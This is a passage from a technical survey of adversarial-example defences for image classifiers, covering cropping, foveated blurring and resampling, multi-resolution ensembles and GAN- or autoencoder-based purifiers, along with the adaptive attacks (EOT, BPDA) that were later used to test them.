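| Object crop | One shifted crop | 33.0% | 43.9% | 31.9% |

When the attacker targets the crop that the network sees, accuracy is about the same as with no crop. The recovery in the last row depends on the defender switching to a crop that the attacker had not considered. Luo and colleagues argue that a defender can always do this, whereas nobody can retrain a network at test time. But this assumes that the defender chooses the crop after the attacker has fixed the perturbation. A white-box attacker knows which crops the defender might use and can prepare for all of them.

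The derivation above shows how. Suppose the defender averages the scores from K crops, and let wₖ be the weights of the linear approximation for crop k. The perturbation then changes the average score by about

(1/K) · Σ wₖ · Tₖ(δ) = [ (1/K) · Σ Tₖᵀwₖ ] · δ

Tₖᵀ maps each weight on the crop back to the corresponding pixels of the original image. The bracket contains one weight for every pixel value of the original image, so the attacker can match δ to the signs of these weights, as for an uncropped linear classifier. This attack is EOT applied to crops, and it also works when the crop is chosen at random. As in the earlier worked example, it fails only if the weights for different crops have little in common.

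That seems unlikely for these crops. Any two of the ten standard crops share at least about 60% of the picture. The last row of the table also shows that a perturbation made for one crop lowers accuracy on another. AlexNet scored 81.2% on a single shifted crop without an attack, and a perturbation aimed at the unshifted crop cut this to 33.0%. An attack that averaged over the shifted crops would probably have cut it further, but Luo and colleagues did not try one.

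The tolerance to cropping that these defences rely on can also help an attacker. *Adversarial example generation with AdaBelief Optimizer and Crop Invariance* (2021) reports that networks have nearly the same loss and accuracy on images after the edges are cropped off, so its attack optimises one perturbation over many cropped copies of an image at once.

### Later attacks on cropping defences

Researchers have attacked a closely related defence using averaged gradients. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) took 30 random crops of 90 × 90 pixels from each 224 × 224 image, enlarged them and averaged the predictions. Each crop covers 16% of the image, so two crops may not overlap. When attackers did not know about the defence, the top averaged prediction was correct for 40% to 60% of ImageNet images. The network could not have exceeded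 76%.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye and colleagues bypassed this defence by applying EOT directly. They don't report accuracy for cropping separately, but they report 0% for the strongest of Guo and colleagues' five defences, at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues considered.

Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, measured how many steps EOT takes against random crops. They used 100 ImageNet images, with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target for each. The network's average confidence in the wrong label reached 0.6 after roughly 20, 35 or 50 steps, depending on the size of the crops. Against preprocessors with no randomness, it reached 0.8 in fewer than 20 steps. They conclude that randomness does not stop a white-box attacker but makes the task "moderately harder", which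 might be enough where the attacker has little time. Athalye and colleagues would not count this as robustness, since a slower attack that still succeeds exposes the same weakness, and fifty steps is few compared with their own attacks.

Luo and colleagues had suggested that combining several fixation points, as human vision does, might make a system more robust. Elsayed, Kornblith and Le (2019) later tested this in *Saccader*. One part of their model looks at the whole image and picks a sequence of 77 × 77 pixel windows from 361 possible positions. Another part classifies the windows, and the model averages the scores. At ε = 2/255, a quarter of the usual ℓ∞ budget, PGD reduced accuracy from 70.1% to 0.3%. SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from random changes to the image, reduced it to 0.2%. SPSA does not differentiate through the choice of windows, so the model's weakness does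 not depend on a usable gradient there.

Saccader is probably the closest thing to a test of the saliency crops, because in both designs the image determines where the system looks. Luo and colleagues observed that SALICON's maps hardly changed under attack, and explained that the perturbations were designed to change the label and not the map. An adaptive attacker could target both, and SALICON's gradients should be available because it is built on the networks under test. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019) reports that attacks on a model that moves its attention over the image in several steps often drew that attention away from the main object.

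No published attack seems to have averaged gradients over Luo and colleagues' own crops, whether standard, shifted or guided by saliency. *Recurrent Attention Model with Log-Polar Mapping is Robust against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) presents the original EOT work as a rebuttal of their proposal, because it produced images that still fool a classifier after scaling and shifting, but that work did not attack their defence. The results for random crops and for Saccader make it unlikely that Luo and colleagues' design would withstand such an attack, but those results come from similar systems.

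Some later work returned to weaker attackers. *SAD* (2020), a defence based on saliency, deals only with black-box attacks. *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy, 2024) tests two models that classify crops, using perturbations computed on other networks. One of them, GFNet, processes a shrunken copy of the whole picture and then a series of sharp crops, whose positions are chosen by a small network. On PGD images made with a ResNet-34 at ε = 8/255, GFNet scored 57.8%, compared with 47.6% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 31.5% for an ordinary one.

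A second comparison, in which the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0% and GFNet 51.9%, favours GFNet because the perturbations were computed on that same ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 therefore faced a white-box attack, while GFNet faced a transferred one. Mukherjee and colleagues say they are not proposing a defence and chose this attacker to see how robust the models are without special training. GFNet's lead over the adversarially trained network may well disappear once the attacker differentiates through the crops, as Saccader's collapse suggests.

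## Foveation by blurring or resampling the edges of the view

The eye takes in the whole scene but loses detail gradually towards the edges, whereas a crop discards everything outside its borders. Cones, the cells responsible for sharp colour vision, are densest in the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina, and become sparser with distance from it. People see less than 1% of their visual field in full detail at any moment and move their eyes to bring other parts into focus.

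V1, the first area of the brain's cortex to process images, favours the centre in the same way. Blauch, Alvarez and Konkle (2026), in *FOVI*, use a standard formula for this:

M(r) = 1 / (r + a)

M(r) is the relative length of V1 that serves each degree of the view at distance r from the fixation point, and a sets how steeply it falls. With their value of a = 0.5 degrees, a spot 4.5 degrees from the fixation point gets a tenth as much length per degree as the centre. They explain this decline as a way to keep V1 small. If every degree of the view got as much length as the centre does, V1 would be about 1.2 metres long, 25 times its actual length.

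Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, suggest that human vision may be robust because people constantly see most of the world blurred and with less colour, and so learn to ignore the fine textures and patterns that adversarial perturbations exploit. Researchers have tested this idea mainly by resampling images unevenly or by blurring them towards the edges.

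### Resampling the image around a fixation point

*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (Reddy, Pant and colleagues, 2020) resamples each image into a new one of the same size, taking most pixels from near a fixation point and progressively fewer from further away. This magnifies the area around the fixation point and squeezes the edges. The fixation point is random during training. At test time, the model uses five fixed points, one at the centre and one towards each corner, and averages the raw scores.

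They compared this model with an ordinary network and with one that averaged five crops, which is close to Luo and colleagues' standard crops. On clean ImageNet images, the resampling model scored 62.9%, against 59.5% for the ordinary network and 61.3% for the crops. A related model processes four crops of increasing size around each fixation point. Under PGD, this model and the resampling model beat the better baseline by up to 30 points at budgets of ε = 0.02 (about 5/255) or less, but the gains disappeared at larger budgets.

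On ten visually distinct ImageNet classes, the resampling model's accuracy fell quickly as perturbations grew, from 84% at ε = 0.005 to 60% at 0.01, 24% at 0.02 and 1% at 0.05. An attack counted as successful only if it pushed the correct label out of the top three, which is lenient with so few classes. On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy was also about zero at 0.05, while Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 31% under the same attack.

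These results are more trustworthy than Luo and colleagues' results for crops, because the attack followed the gradient through the resampling. The five fixation points never change, so the attacker faces no randomness. Reddy and colleagues also checked for obfuscated gradients. They found that PGD was more effective than a one-step attack, perturbations transferred from an ordinary network, and BPDA. Most of their attacks took only five steps, but the advantage over the baselines was roughly the same with twenty.

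Reddy and colleagues then asked which part of the resampling helped. Uniformly shrinking part of the image and enlarging it again did worse than the better baseline, and plain crops did worse than the resampling model. The remaining explanation is that sampling the image unevenly helped. They speculate that uneven sampling pushes the network to rely on larger features, which small perturbations disturb less, but they did not test this.

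### R-Blur step by step

Shah and Raj's method, R-Blur, leaves every pixel in place and reduces the detail and colour around it. It has five steps.

1. Add Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve) to the image, to imitate the irregular firing of cells in the retina.
2. Measure how far each pixel (x, y) is from the fixation point (x_f, y_f), as a share of the width W of the field of view: e = max(|x − x_f|, |y − y_f|) / W. Pixels at the same distance form a square ring, which makes the blurring quicker to compute.
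3. Estimate two kinds of acuity at each pixel. Colour acuity, D_C, imitates the cones and is highest at the fixation point. Grey acuity, D_R, imitates the rods, which detect light but not colour. It is lowest at the fixation point and rises to at most 0.12.
4. Make a colour copy and a grey copy of the noisy image, and blur each one by an amount that depends on its own acuity D: σ = 0.05 · W · (1 − D). Here σ is the width of the blur in pixels.
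5. Mix the two copies at each pixel, weighting each by its acuity: v = (v_C · D_C + v_R · D_R) / (D_C + D_R).

For an image 224 pixels wide, σ is 0 where acuity is 1, and 5.6 pixels where acuity is 0.5. Since grey acuity never exceeds 0.12, the grey copy is blurred by almost 10 pixels or more everywhere. Where colour acuity is 0.06 and grey acuity is 0.11, the output is about 35% colour copy and 65% grey copy.

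Shah and Raj round the acuities to a few levels to save computation. They can also enlarge the sharp region by merging the innermost levels, which they compare to stepping back from a picture. Accuracy was highest with a sharp square 48 pixels wide, which covers less than 5% of a 224 × 224 image.

During training the fixation point is random. At test time it comes from DeepGaze-III, a network that predicts where people look. The system first fixates the top-left corner, blurs the image accordingly and gets a heat map of likely fixation points. It draws the next point from the map, masks the area around it so that later points land elsewhere, and repeats this until it has five. It then averages the classifier's scores over the five views.

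### R-Blur compared with other defences

Shah and Raj tested R-Blur on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, Ecoset and Ecoset-10. Ecoset has 1.4 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, and Ecoset-10 contains ten of those categories. They used 25 steps of Auto-PGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, but didn't run AutoAttack's other attacks.

They compared it with Reddy and colleagues' resampling, which they call R-Warp, and with Dapello and colleagues' VOneBlock, which replaces a network's first layers with a fixed model of V1, including the random variation in its cells' responses. Another baseline averaged an ordinary network's scores over five randomly rotated, shifted and sheared copies of the image. The adversarially trained network was trained on perturbations of up to ε = 0.008. The corruptions in the table are 17 kinds of ordinary damage, such as fog, motion blur and JPEG compression, at five levels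 of severity.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, Auto-PGD | ImageNet, corruptions | Ecoset, clean | Ecoset, Auto-PGD | Ecoset, corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 70.3% | 0.1% | 33.6% | 71.2% | 0.8% | 39.4% |
| Five altered copies | 68.3% | 2.0% | 30.8% | 67.6% | 3.6% | 35.8% |
| R-Warp | 67.7% | 2.2% | 32.5% | 71.1% | 4.5% | 40.0% |
| VOneBlock | 68.7% | 11.9% | 35.8% | 72.0% | 16.1% | 40.7% |
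| R-Blur | 60.5% | 17.2% | 39.0% | 63.3% | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Adversarial training | 61.3% | 43.5% | 34.2% | 61.1% | 47.5% | 38.5% |

Shah and Raj report that R-Blur scores 12 to 25 points higher than the undefended network on perturbed images, up to 33 points higher than R-Warp and up to 15 points higher than VOneBlock. These gains are for small ℓ∞ budgets, which ranged from 0.002 to 0.008 (about 0.5/255 to 2/255) on ImageNet and Ecoset. At 0.004, about 1/255, R-Blur's accuracy had fallen to between 18% and 22%, while the baselines were at zero.

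R-Warp did barely better than averaging five altered copies of the image, so most of its small gain in this test could come from averaging several views. Reddy and colleagues' own comparison with crops had instead suggested that the gain came from the uneven sampling. Shah and Raj's test differed from theirs in using a stronger attack, more classes and fixation points from the gaze model.

Adversarial training was far more robust to the attack than R-Blur, and both lowered clean accuracy by 8 to 10 points, so adversarial training is the better choice for a defender who cares mainly about attacks. VOneBlock reduced clean accuracy the least of the biological methods, losing less than two points on ImageNet and gaining slightly on Ecoset.

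On ordinary corruptions, R-Blur scored about 7 points higher on Ecoset and 5 points higher on ImageNet than adversarial training, which did about as well as no defence. Shah and Raj left Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur out of this test because R-Blur applies both. R-Blur did especially well on the other kinds of noise, perhaps because its network had trained on noisy images, although Shah and Raj point out that robustness to one type of noise does not usually carry over to others.

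### How much comes from the noise

The first step of R-Blur adds the same amount of noise at every distance from the fixation point, so it has little to do with foveation. To measure what each component contributed, Shah and Raj removed them one at a time and attacked the resulting networks on Ecoset-10 at ε = 0.008. The network with all the components was about 45% accurate under this attack, compared with close to zero for an undefended network.

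Removing the noise during training lowered accuracy under attack the most. Removing the adaptive blur had the next largest effect, followed by using one central fixation point instead of five. Keeping full colour made only a slight difference. Replacing the adaptive blur with an equally strong blur over the whole image improved robustness very little and lowered clean accuracy, so keeping part of the image sharp matters.

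Other experiments in the paper also suggest that the noise is important. Adding more of it raised accuracy under attack with little harm to clean accuracy, which Shah and Raj think is possible because the blur smooths the noise out. The strength of the blur hardly mattered once the constant in step 4 exceeded 0.01, a fifth of the value they used, so a blur much weaker than the one they chose to imitate the eye can still help.

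They also measured certified accuracy, which counts only images whose label provably cannot change within a given distance. A network trained with Gaussian noise but no foveation did slightly better than R-Blur when the test noise matched the training noise, but R-Blur did better when the test noise was twice as strong, by more than 10 points on ImageNet at the largest distance. An R-Blur network trained without noise kept more than half the certified accuracy of one trained with it. Because certification adds noise to the images, these results don't isolate the effect of foveation.

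The main comparison under Auto-PGD leaves out the network trained on noise alone, the control that would best separate the two effects. Judging from the experiments Shah and Raj did run, the noise seems to be the largest single contributor, with a real but smaller contribution from the uneven blur and the multiple fixations.

### Fixations and randomness during the attack

R-Blur draws noise and fixation points at random, and Shah and Raj explain in an appendix how they handled both during the attack. They drew the noise once and used it for every test image. This helps the attacker, who can compute gradients for exactly the noise the classifier will use. Fresh noise each time would make a white-box attack harder, so in this respect the reported accuracy may be too low.

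Shah and Raj computed the fixation points on the clean image and did not update them during or after the attack. The attacker therefore knew the fixation points but could not change them. In real use the system would choose them from the perturbed image, so an adaptive attacker could try to steer them. DeepGaze-III computes its heat maps from features of the network under attack, so gradients should be available to the attacker for every step except the random draw of each point.

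Steering the fixation points could do serious damage, because R-Blur's prediction depends on them. In another experiment, Shah and Raj tried 49 fixation points per image and counted the image as correct if any of them gave the right label. Clean accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on ImageNet and 11 on Ecoset, and some images were classified correctly from only a few of the fixation points. An attacker would look for a set of points from which the object is hard to recognise. But a perturbation made for one set of fixation points may work less well if it accidentally moves them. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

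Shah and Raj ran three checks for obfuscated gradients. Increasing the attack from 25 to 50 steps lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Replacing the gradient of R-Blur with a pass-through, as in BPDA, made the attack weaker, which suggests that the true gradient was useful. Averaging ten gradients per step made no difference, but this check means little if the noise was still frozen, because all ten gradients would have been identical. Shah and Raj do not say whether the noise was frozen.

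They also argue that R-Blur avoids the problem because its blur and loss of colour are fully differentiable, but differentiability alone isn't enough. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes severe gradient masking in models whose front end is fully differentiable and has no step, such as JPEG compression, that shatters the gradient. The checks on step count and the pass-through gradient are better evidence.

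### Textures and several resolutions at once

Gant, Banburski and Deza (2021) instead imitated peripheral vision by changing the textures in an image so that it looks the same as the original to a person who sees it out of the corner of the eye. Shah and Raj report that networks trained on these images were more robust, with 40% accuracy at ε = 0.005 under a five-step PGD attack. They compare this with almost 50% for R-Blur at ε = 0.008 under 25 steps of Auto-PGD, but they did not run the texture transform themselves. The R-Blur figure must come from an easier dataset than ImageNet, where R-Blur scored far lower, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

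In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave the network the whole image at several resolutions together, with no fixation point. For each resolution dᵢ, the defence computes

xᵢ = enlarge( shrink(x, dᵢ) + noise ) + noise

and stacks the results into a single input. It also applies small random shifts and changes of colour and contrast. A simple classifier reads the signals at each of several layers of the network, and the defence combines their answers using a rule called CrossMax. The rule first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. It then subtracts, for each class, the highest score that any layer gave it. The final score for a class is the third-highest of what remains. A single fooled layer should then have little influence on the answer.

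Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, under standard attacks and without adversarial training. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was above 90%. The gradients also looked meaningful, because an unlimited attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced cat-like features, an effect researchers had previously seen in robust networks.

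Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested this more thoroughly in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They plotted the loss around an image and found that it was full of spikes, but became much smoother when they froze the defence's randomness. They then tried the original evaluation's attack on a modified version of the defence that was guaranteed to have an adversarial image near every input. A strong enough attack should find one every time, but this attack did so only 60% of the time.

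They then trained the defence using its official code and attacked 100 test images at ε = 8/255, adding one improvement at a time.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

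The most important change was to replace CrossMax with a plain average while computing the perturbation, then test the perturbed image on the defence with CrossMax restored. CrossMax passes on one layer's score for each class, and a small change to the image can alter which layer that is, so the gradient is a poor guide, much as in k-winners-take-all. Final accuracies were 10.9% and 13.6%, counting an image as broken if either of two attacks succeeded. By comparison, Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network still has 44% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

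Zhang and colleagues could not test the strongest reported versions, which used larger networks and adversarial training, because those models are not public. Their results therefore cover only the version without adversarial training, which is the one that would have been a new kind of defence. They conclude that interpretable gradients do not prove robustness, and note that ME-Net also had interpretable gradients but low accuracy under attack.

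The first version of the re-evaluation's attack also had a mistake, which Fort (2025) reported in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the 8/255 limit from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. The perturbations could therefore grow by 8/255 at every stage, and some reached 160/255, 20 times the limit. The accuracies in the table come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the adversarial images to disk and checking them with a separate program used only for that check.

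Fort still maintains that the defence has some robustness, and that attacks within the proper limit often change the image in ways that make sense to a person. If a perturbed cat has started to look like a dog, it is less clear that the classifier has made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their own adversarial images had changed in this way, including a cat that became a dog, but others had not. Such changes may account for some of the errors, but they would have to account for most of them to restore the original claim.

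### Foveated models of 2026

Much recent work on foveation aims to save computation. Blauch and colleagues' FOVI lets a network sample an image as the retina does, more densely near the fixation point. With 64 × 64 samples from a 256 × 256 image, moderate foveation classified clean ImageNet images more accurately than uniform sampling. They also adapted DINOv3, a large pre-trained vision model, to this kind of input.

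Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026) also claim robustness in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*. Their Foveated Dynamic Transformer builds on DeiT, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. In every block of the network, the model computes features for each token at three scales, then either processes the token or passes it on unchanged. A training penalty pushes the share of processed tokens towards a chosen target, such as 50%. The model resembles the eye only loosely because, as Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge, every location gets the same three scales, so nothing becomes blurrier with distance from the centre of gaze.

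They trained the model on 100 ImageNet classes, without adversarial images, and report an average improvement of 27% over DeiT across 12 attacks. This improvement is relative, with average accuracy rising from 26.3% to 33.3%. The average includes plain Gaussian noise, where both models score about 75%, and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that skips the search over the constant c, where both score above 67%.

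Seven of the other attacks are variants of the gradient-sign method or PGD at ε = 8/255, with one to ten steps. Two are ten-step versions of Auto-PGD at the same budget, and one is a five-step ℓ2 attack. The last is an ℓ∞ PGD attack with a larger budget of 0.1, but its five steps of 2/255 can cover less than half of that distance.

The average does not show how effective the strongest attacks were. The strongest at 8/255 was a ten-step gradient-sign method with momentum, in which each step keeps part of the previous step's direction.

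| Model | Clean | Average over all 13 tests | Auto-PGD | Momentum attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 80.9% | 26.3% | 8.9% | 0.9% |
| Foveated, 100% of tokens | 84.5% | 32.5% | 7.1% | 2.5% |
| Foveated, 50% of tokens | 81.9% | 33.3% | 15.2% | 3.1% |
| Foveated, 20% of tokens | 75.4% | 45.9% | 46.7% | 16.6% |

With a target of 50%, the momentum attack reduced accuracy to 3.1%, so the model has almost no robustness at this budget. Accuracy was much higher under Auto-PGD than under the momentum attack, even for DeiT, which has no defence, so ten steps were evidently too few for Auto-PGD.

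None of the attacks was adaptive. Akkaya and colleagues ran attacks from TorchAttacks, a public software library, on the model as it works at test time, when it makes a hard yes-or-no decision about whether to process each token. That decision has no useful gradient, so the attacks can follow the gradient through the tokens the model has chosen but cannot use it to find how to make the model skip the patches that show the dog. During training, the model uses a smooth approximation of this decision. An attacker could use the same approximation on the backward pass, which would be a BPDA attack, but Akkaya and colleagues state that they did not.

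In the table, accuracy under both attacks rises as the model skips more tokens, and with no skipping its accuracy under Auto-PGD is below DeiT's. Skipping patches may remove part of the perturbation, but hard decisions that block more of the gradient would produce the same pattern. Only an adaptive attack could distinguish between these explanations.

Another retinal model shows clearer signs of obfuscated gradients. In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) model gap junctions, the electrical links through which neighbouring retinal cells smooth out each other's signals, as a filter that processes every part of the image the same way. They put this filter in front of three standard networks and trained them on images with random black and white specks. ResNet-50 then scored 75.7% under the one-step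 attack and 83.1% under PGD, and Inception-V3 scored 79.4% and 85.0%. In both networks the iterative attack, PGD, did worse than the one-step attack, which is the first of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs.

Yue and colleagues also rewrote the filter as a 600-layer network and found that its advantage disappeared when they let gradients pass through it during training. They connect this to the lack of feedback from the cortex to the retina. A simpler explanation is that the filter had been preventing the attack from using the gradient.

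## Purifying images with GANs and other early generative models

Blurring an image removes fine detail whether or not an attacker put it there. A purifier is meant to be more selective, and it works by rebuilding the image with a generative model, a network that has learned to produce images like those in a training set. The early purifiers, from 2017 and 2018, used several kinds of generative model, but the argument for purification was much the same.

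### Generators, discriminators and latent codes

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks that compete during training. The generator G turns a short list of random numbers z, the latent code, into an image G(z). The discriminator D receives an image and estimates the probability that it came from the training set and not from the generator. Both networks adjust the same quantity, in opposite directions:

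min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The discriminator raises this quantity by giving real images x high probabilities and generated images low ones. The generator lowers it by producing images to which the discriminator gives high probabilities. In theory, the best generator produces images with the same distribution as the training images. In practice, GANs are hard to train, though a variant called the Wasserstein GAN drops the logarithms and trains more stably.

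A latent code is much shorter than an image. An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixel values, while its code might have 100 numbers. As z varies, G(z) therefore covers only a thin surface in the space of all 784-pixel images, most of which look like static.

### Moving an image back to the data manifold

Researchers call the set of images that resemble the training data the data manifold, and picture it as a thin surface in the space of all possible images. Purification assumes that normal images lie on or near this manifold and that adversarial images lie slightly off it, where the classifier has had no training. Moving an image to the nearest point on the manifold should then remove the perturbation and keep the object.

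In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images. A PixelCNN predicts each colour value of an image from the values before it, and multiplying these predicted probabilities gives the probability of the whole image. Adversarial perturbations of 8/255 typically made images several orders of magnitude less probable, although the PixelCNN had no information about the attacks or the classifier.

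Random noise of the same size also made images less probable, but an ordinary classifier still labelled 87% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 92% of clean ones. Low probability alone is therefore not enough to fool a classifier. A purifier could still work, because it only has to remove the perturbation, whatever makes it harmful.

Suppose that near some digit the manifold is a flat 100-dimensional sheet in the 784-dimensional space, and the classifier's score is linear with weights w. Moving x + δ to the nearest point on the sheet keeps the part of δ that runs along the sheet and removes the rest. A perturbation in a random direction keeps only about 100/784 of its squared length, or 36% of its length.

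An attacker who knows about the purifier can choose δ along the sheet, so that purification removes none of it. The best such perturbation follows the part of w that runs along the sheet. If w points in a random direction, this part is 36% as long as w, so the attacker needs a perturbation about 2.8 times as long as before. The factor is smaller if more of w runs along the sheet, as it probably does in a network trained on images from the sheet. In this example, purification multiplies the length of the perturbation the attacker needs by a fixed factor but does not prevent the attack.

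### Cleaning an image in one pass

The simplest purifiers send the image through a single network. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses autoencoders, which compress an image and then rebuild it, and trains them only on normal images. It first runs detectors on the image. One type rejects images that the autoencoder rebuilds badly, and another rejects images whose label probabilities change too much after rebuilding. If the image passes, the classifier receives the rebuilt version. Meng and Chen intended the detectors to catch images far from the manifold of normal images and the rebuilding step to repair those close to it.

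MagNet correctly classified or rejected more than 99% of the MNIST images from nine of the ten attacks tried when the attackers did not know its parameters. But when Meng and Chen aimed Carlini and Wagner's attack at the autoencoder that rebuilds the images, every adversarial image fooled MagNet. They considered this unavoidable because an autoencoder followed by a classifier is just another imperfect classifier.

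Meng and Chen therefore settled for defending against an attacker who knows everything about the defence except its trained parameters. The defender trains many autoencoders, penalising similarity between them during training, and picks one at random for each image or session. Accuracy against Carlini and Wagner's attack rose from 0% to 80%.

This gain disappeared against a better attack with the same limits on knowledge. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 autoencoders and searched for a perturbation that worked through all of them and passed stricter detectors than MagNet's. The resulting images also fooled the defender's 16 autoencoders, which the search had not used. The method resembles EOT, but it averages over networks the attacker trained instead of the defender's.

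In *APE-GAN*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017) also used a GAN to purify images. Their generator takes a perturbed image instead of a latent code and outputs a repaired one. They trained it on pairs of one-step adversarial images and their clean originals. One part of the loss measures the pixel difference from the original, and the other rewards the generator when the discriminator classifies its output as clean.

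APE-GAN worked on small images and on ImageNet, where it raised accuracy from 27.1% to 59.9% under one-step perturbations at 8/255 and from 0.3% to 73.9% under Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack. Clean accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. Shen and colleagues described these attacks as white-box, but the attacker had access only to the classifier, not the generator.

Carlini and Wagner ran their ℓ2 attack on the generator and classifier together. The table gives the average length of the perturbation needed to produce a randomly chosen wrong label.

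| Defence | Dataset | Attack success | ℓ2 length, undefended | ℓ2 length, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 100% | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.72 |

The defences made the attacker use perturbations between 6% and 67% longer, well short of the factor of 2.8 in the flat-sheet example. APE-GAN could even move attacked images further from the clean originals. Carlini and Wagner measured an average distance of 4.3 before repair and 5.8 after it, because the attack had found changes that the generator amplified.

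### PixelDefend and its long chain of predictions

MagNet and APE-GAN have usable gradients, so an attacker can differentiate through them. Song and colleagues' purifier, PixelDefend, is much harder to differentiate. It looks for the most probable image near the one it receives:

maximise p(x*) subject to ‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε_defend

Here p is the probability under the PixelCNN. Finding the exact answer takes too much computation, so PixelDefend works through the image in reading order. It replaces each colour value with the most probable one within ε_defend of the original, given the values it has already cleaned. On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues set ε_defend to 16 on the 0–255 colour scale. A smaller limit may not undo the perturbation, and a much larger one would let PixelDefend turn every picture into the same highly probable image. With the limit at 16, PixelDefend lowered an ordinary network's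 accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%.

With perturbations of up to 8/255, the strongest attack tested reduced that network's accuracy to 0% without a defence and to 46% with PixelDefend. A network trained on one-step adversarial images reached 69% with PixelDefend, compared with 32% for the best defence without it. The attacker computed the perturbations on the classifier alone, without PixelDefend.

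Song and colleagues considered an attack on the whole system and argued that it should be difficult. PixelDefend makes 3,072 predictions in sequence for a CIFAR-10 image, and when they tried to backpropagate through the chain, the gradient vanished and the attack returned the original images unchanged. The attempt took about 10 hours for 100 images. They also argued that because the PixelCNN and the classifier have separate parameters, a change that makes an image look probable is unlikely to also fool the classifier.

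Only the argument about separate parameters suggests that adversarial images might be rare. The others concern the difficulty of finding them with gradients, which BPDA avoids. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye and colleagues replaced PixelDefend with the identity function when computing gradients, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at ε = 0.031. The system they attacked was not exactly the original, because they used a newer version of the PixelCNN for which a trained model was available. Adding PixelDefend to Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network made it no more robust.

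### Defense-GAN as an algorithm

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, replaced the image with the nearest one that a GAN could generate. They trained a Wasserstein GAN on clean images only. To classify an image x, the defence follows these steps:

1. Draw R latent codes at random.
2. From each one, take L steps of gradient descent on ‖G(z) − x‖², the squared distance between the generated image and x.
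3. Keep the code z* that gives the smallest distance.
4. Classify G(z*) in place of x.

The gradient descent changes the latent code and keeps the generator's weights fixed. Samangouei and colleagues point out that, as an ideal GAN trains, the expected distance from a real image to the nearest generated one shrinks to zero, so clean images would pass through almost unchanged. They expected the perturbation to disappear because it does not follow the distribution the GAN has learned.

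The number of steps must be neither too small nor too large. The table shows accuracy on MNIST with R = 10 for clean images and for one-step adversarial images (ε = 0.3) that the attacker computed on a substitute network.

| Steps L | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 200 | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 800 | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

Clean accuracy keeps rising because a longer search rebuilds the digit more faithfully. Under attack, however, the search fits x + δ rather than x. The early steps probably settle the overall shape of the digit, which accounts for most of the distance. Later steps reduce the remaining distance by fitting finer details, including whatever part of δ the generator can reproduce. The number of random starts also matters, because a single search often gets stuck. With 100 steps, accuracy under attack was 53.3%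 with one start and 94.6% with twenty.

Samangouei and colleagues also used the final distance ‖G(z*) − x‖² as a detector, like MagNet's, treating an image as an attack if the distance exceeds a threshold. This worked well with many steps and starts, but small perturbations were difficult to detect without also rejecting clean images.

### Defense-GAN's own white-box tests

For their main white-box tests, Samangouei and colleagues used L = 200 and R = 10. On MNIST, their classifier A had 99.7% accuracy on clean images. Under the one-step attack at ε = 0.3, its accuracy was 98.8% with Defense-GAN, 19.1% with MagNet and 21.7% with no defence. Under Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, it was 98.9% with Defense-GAN, 3.8% with MagNet and 14.1% with no defence.

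They attributed the difference to the search loop. The final code z* depends on the image through all L steps, so an attacker has to "unroll" the loop and apply the chain rule at every step. They argued that this becomes prohibitive as L grows, citing classifier A's accuracy under the one-step attack, which rose from 94.7% at L = 25 to 98.8% at L = 200.

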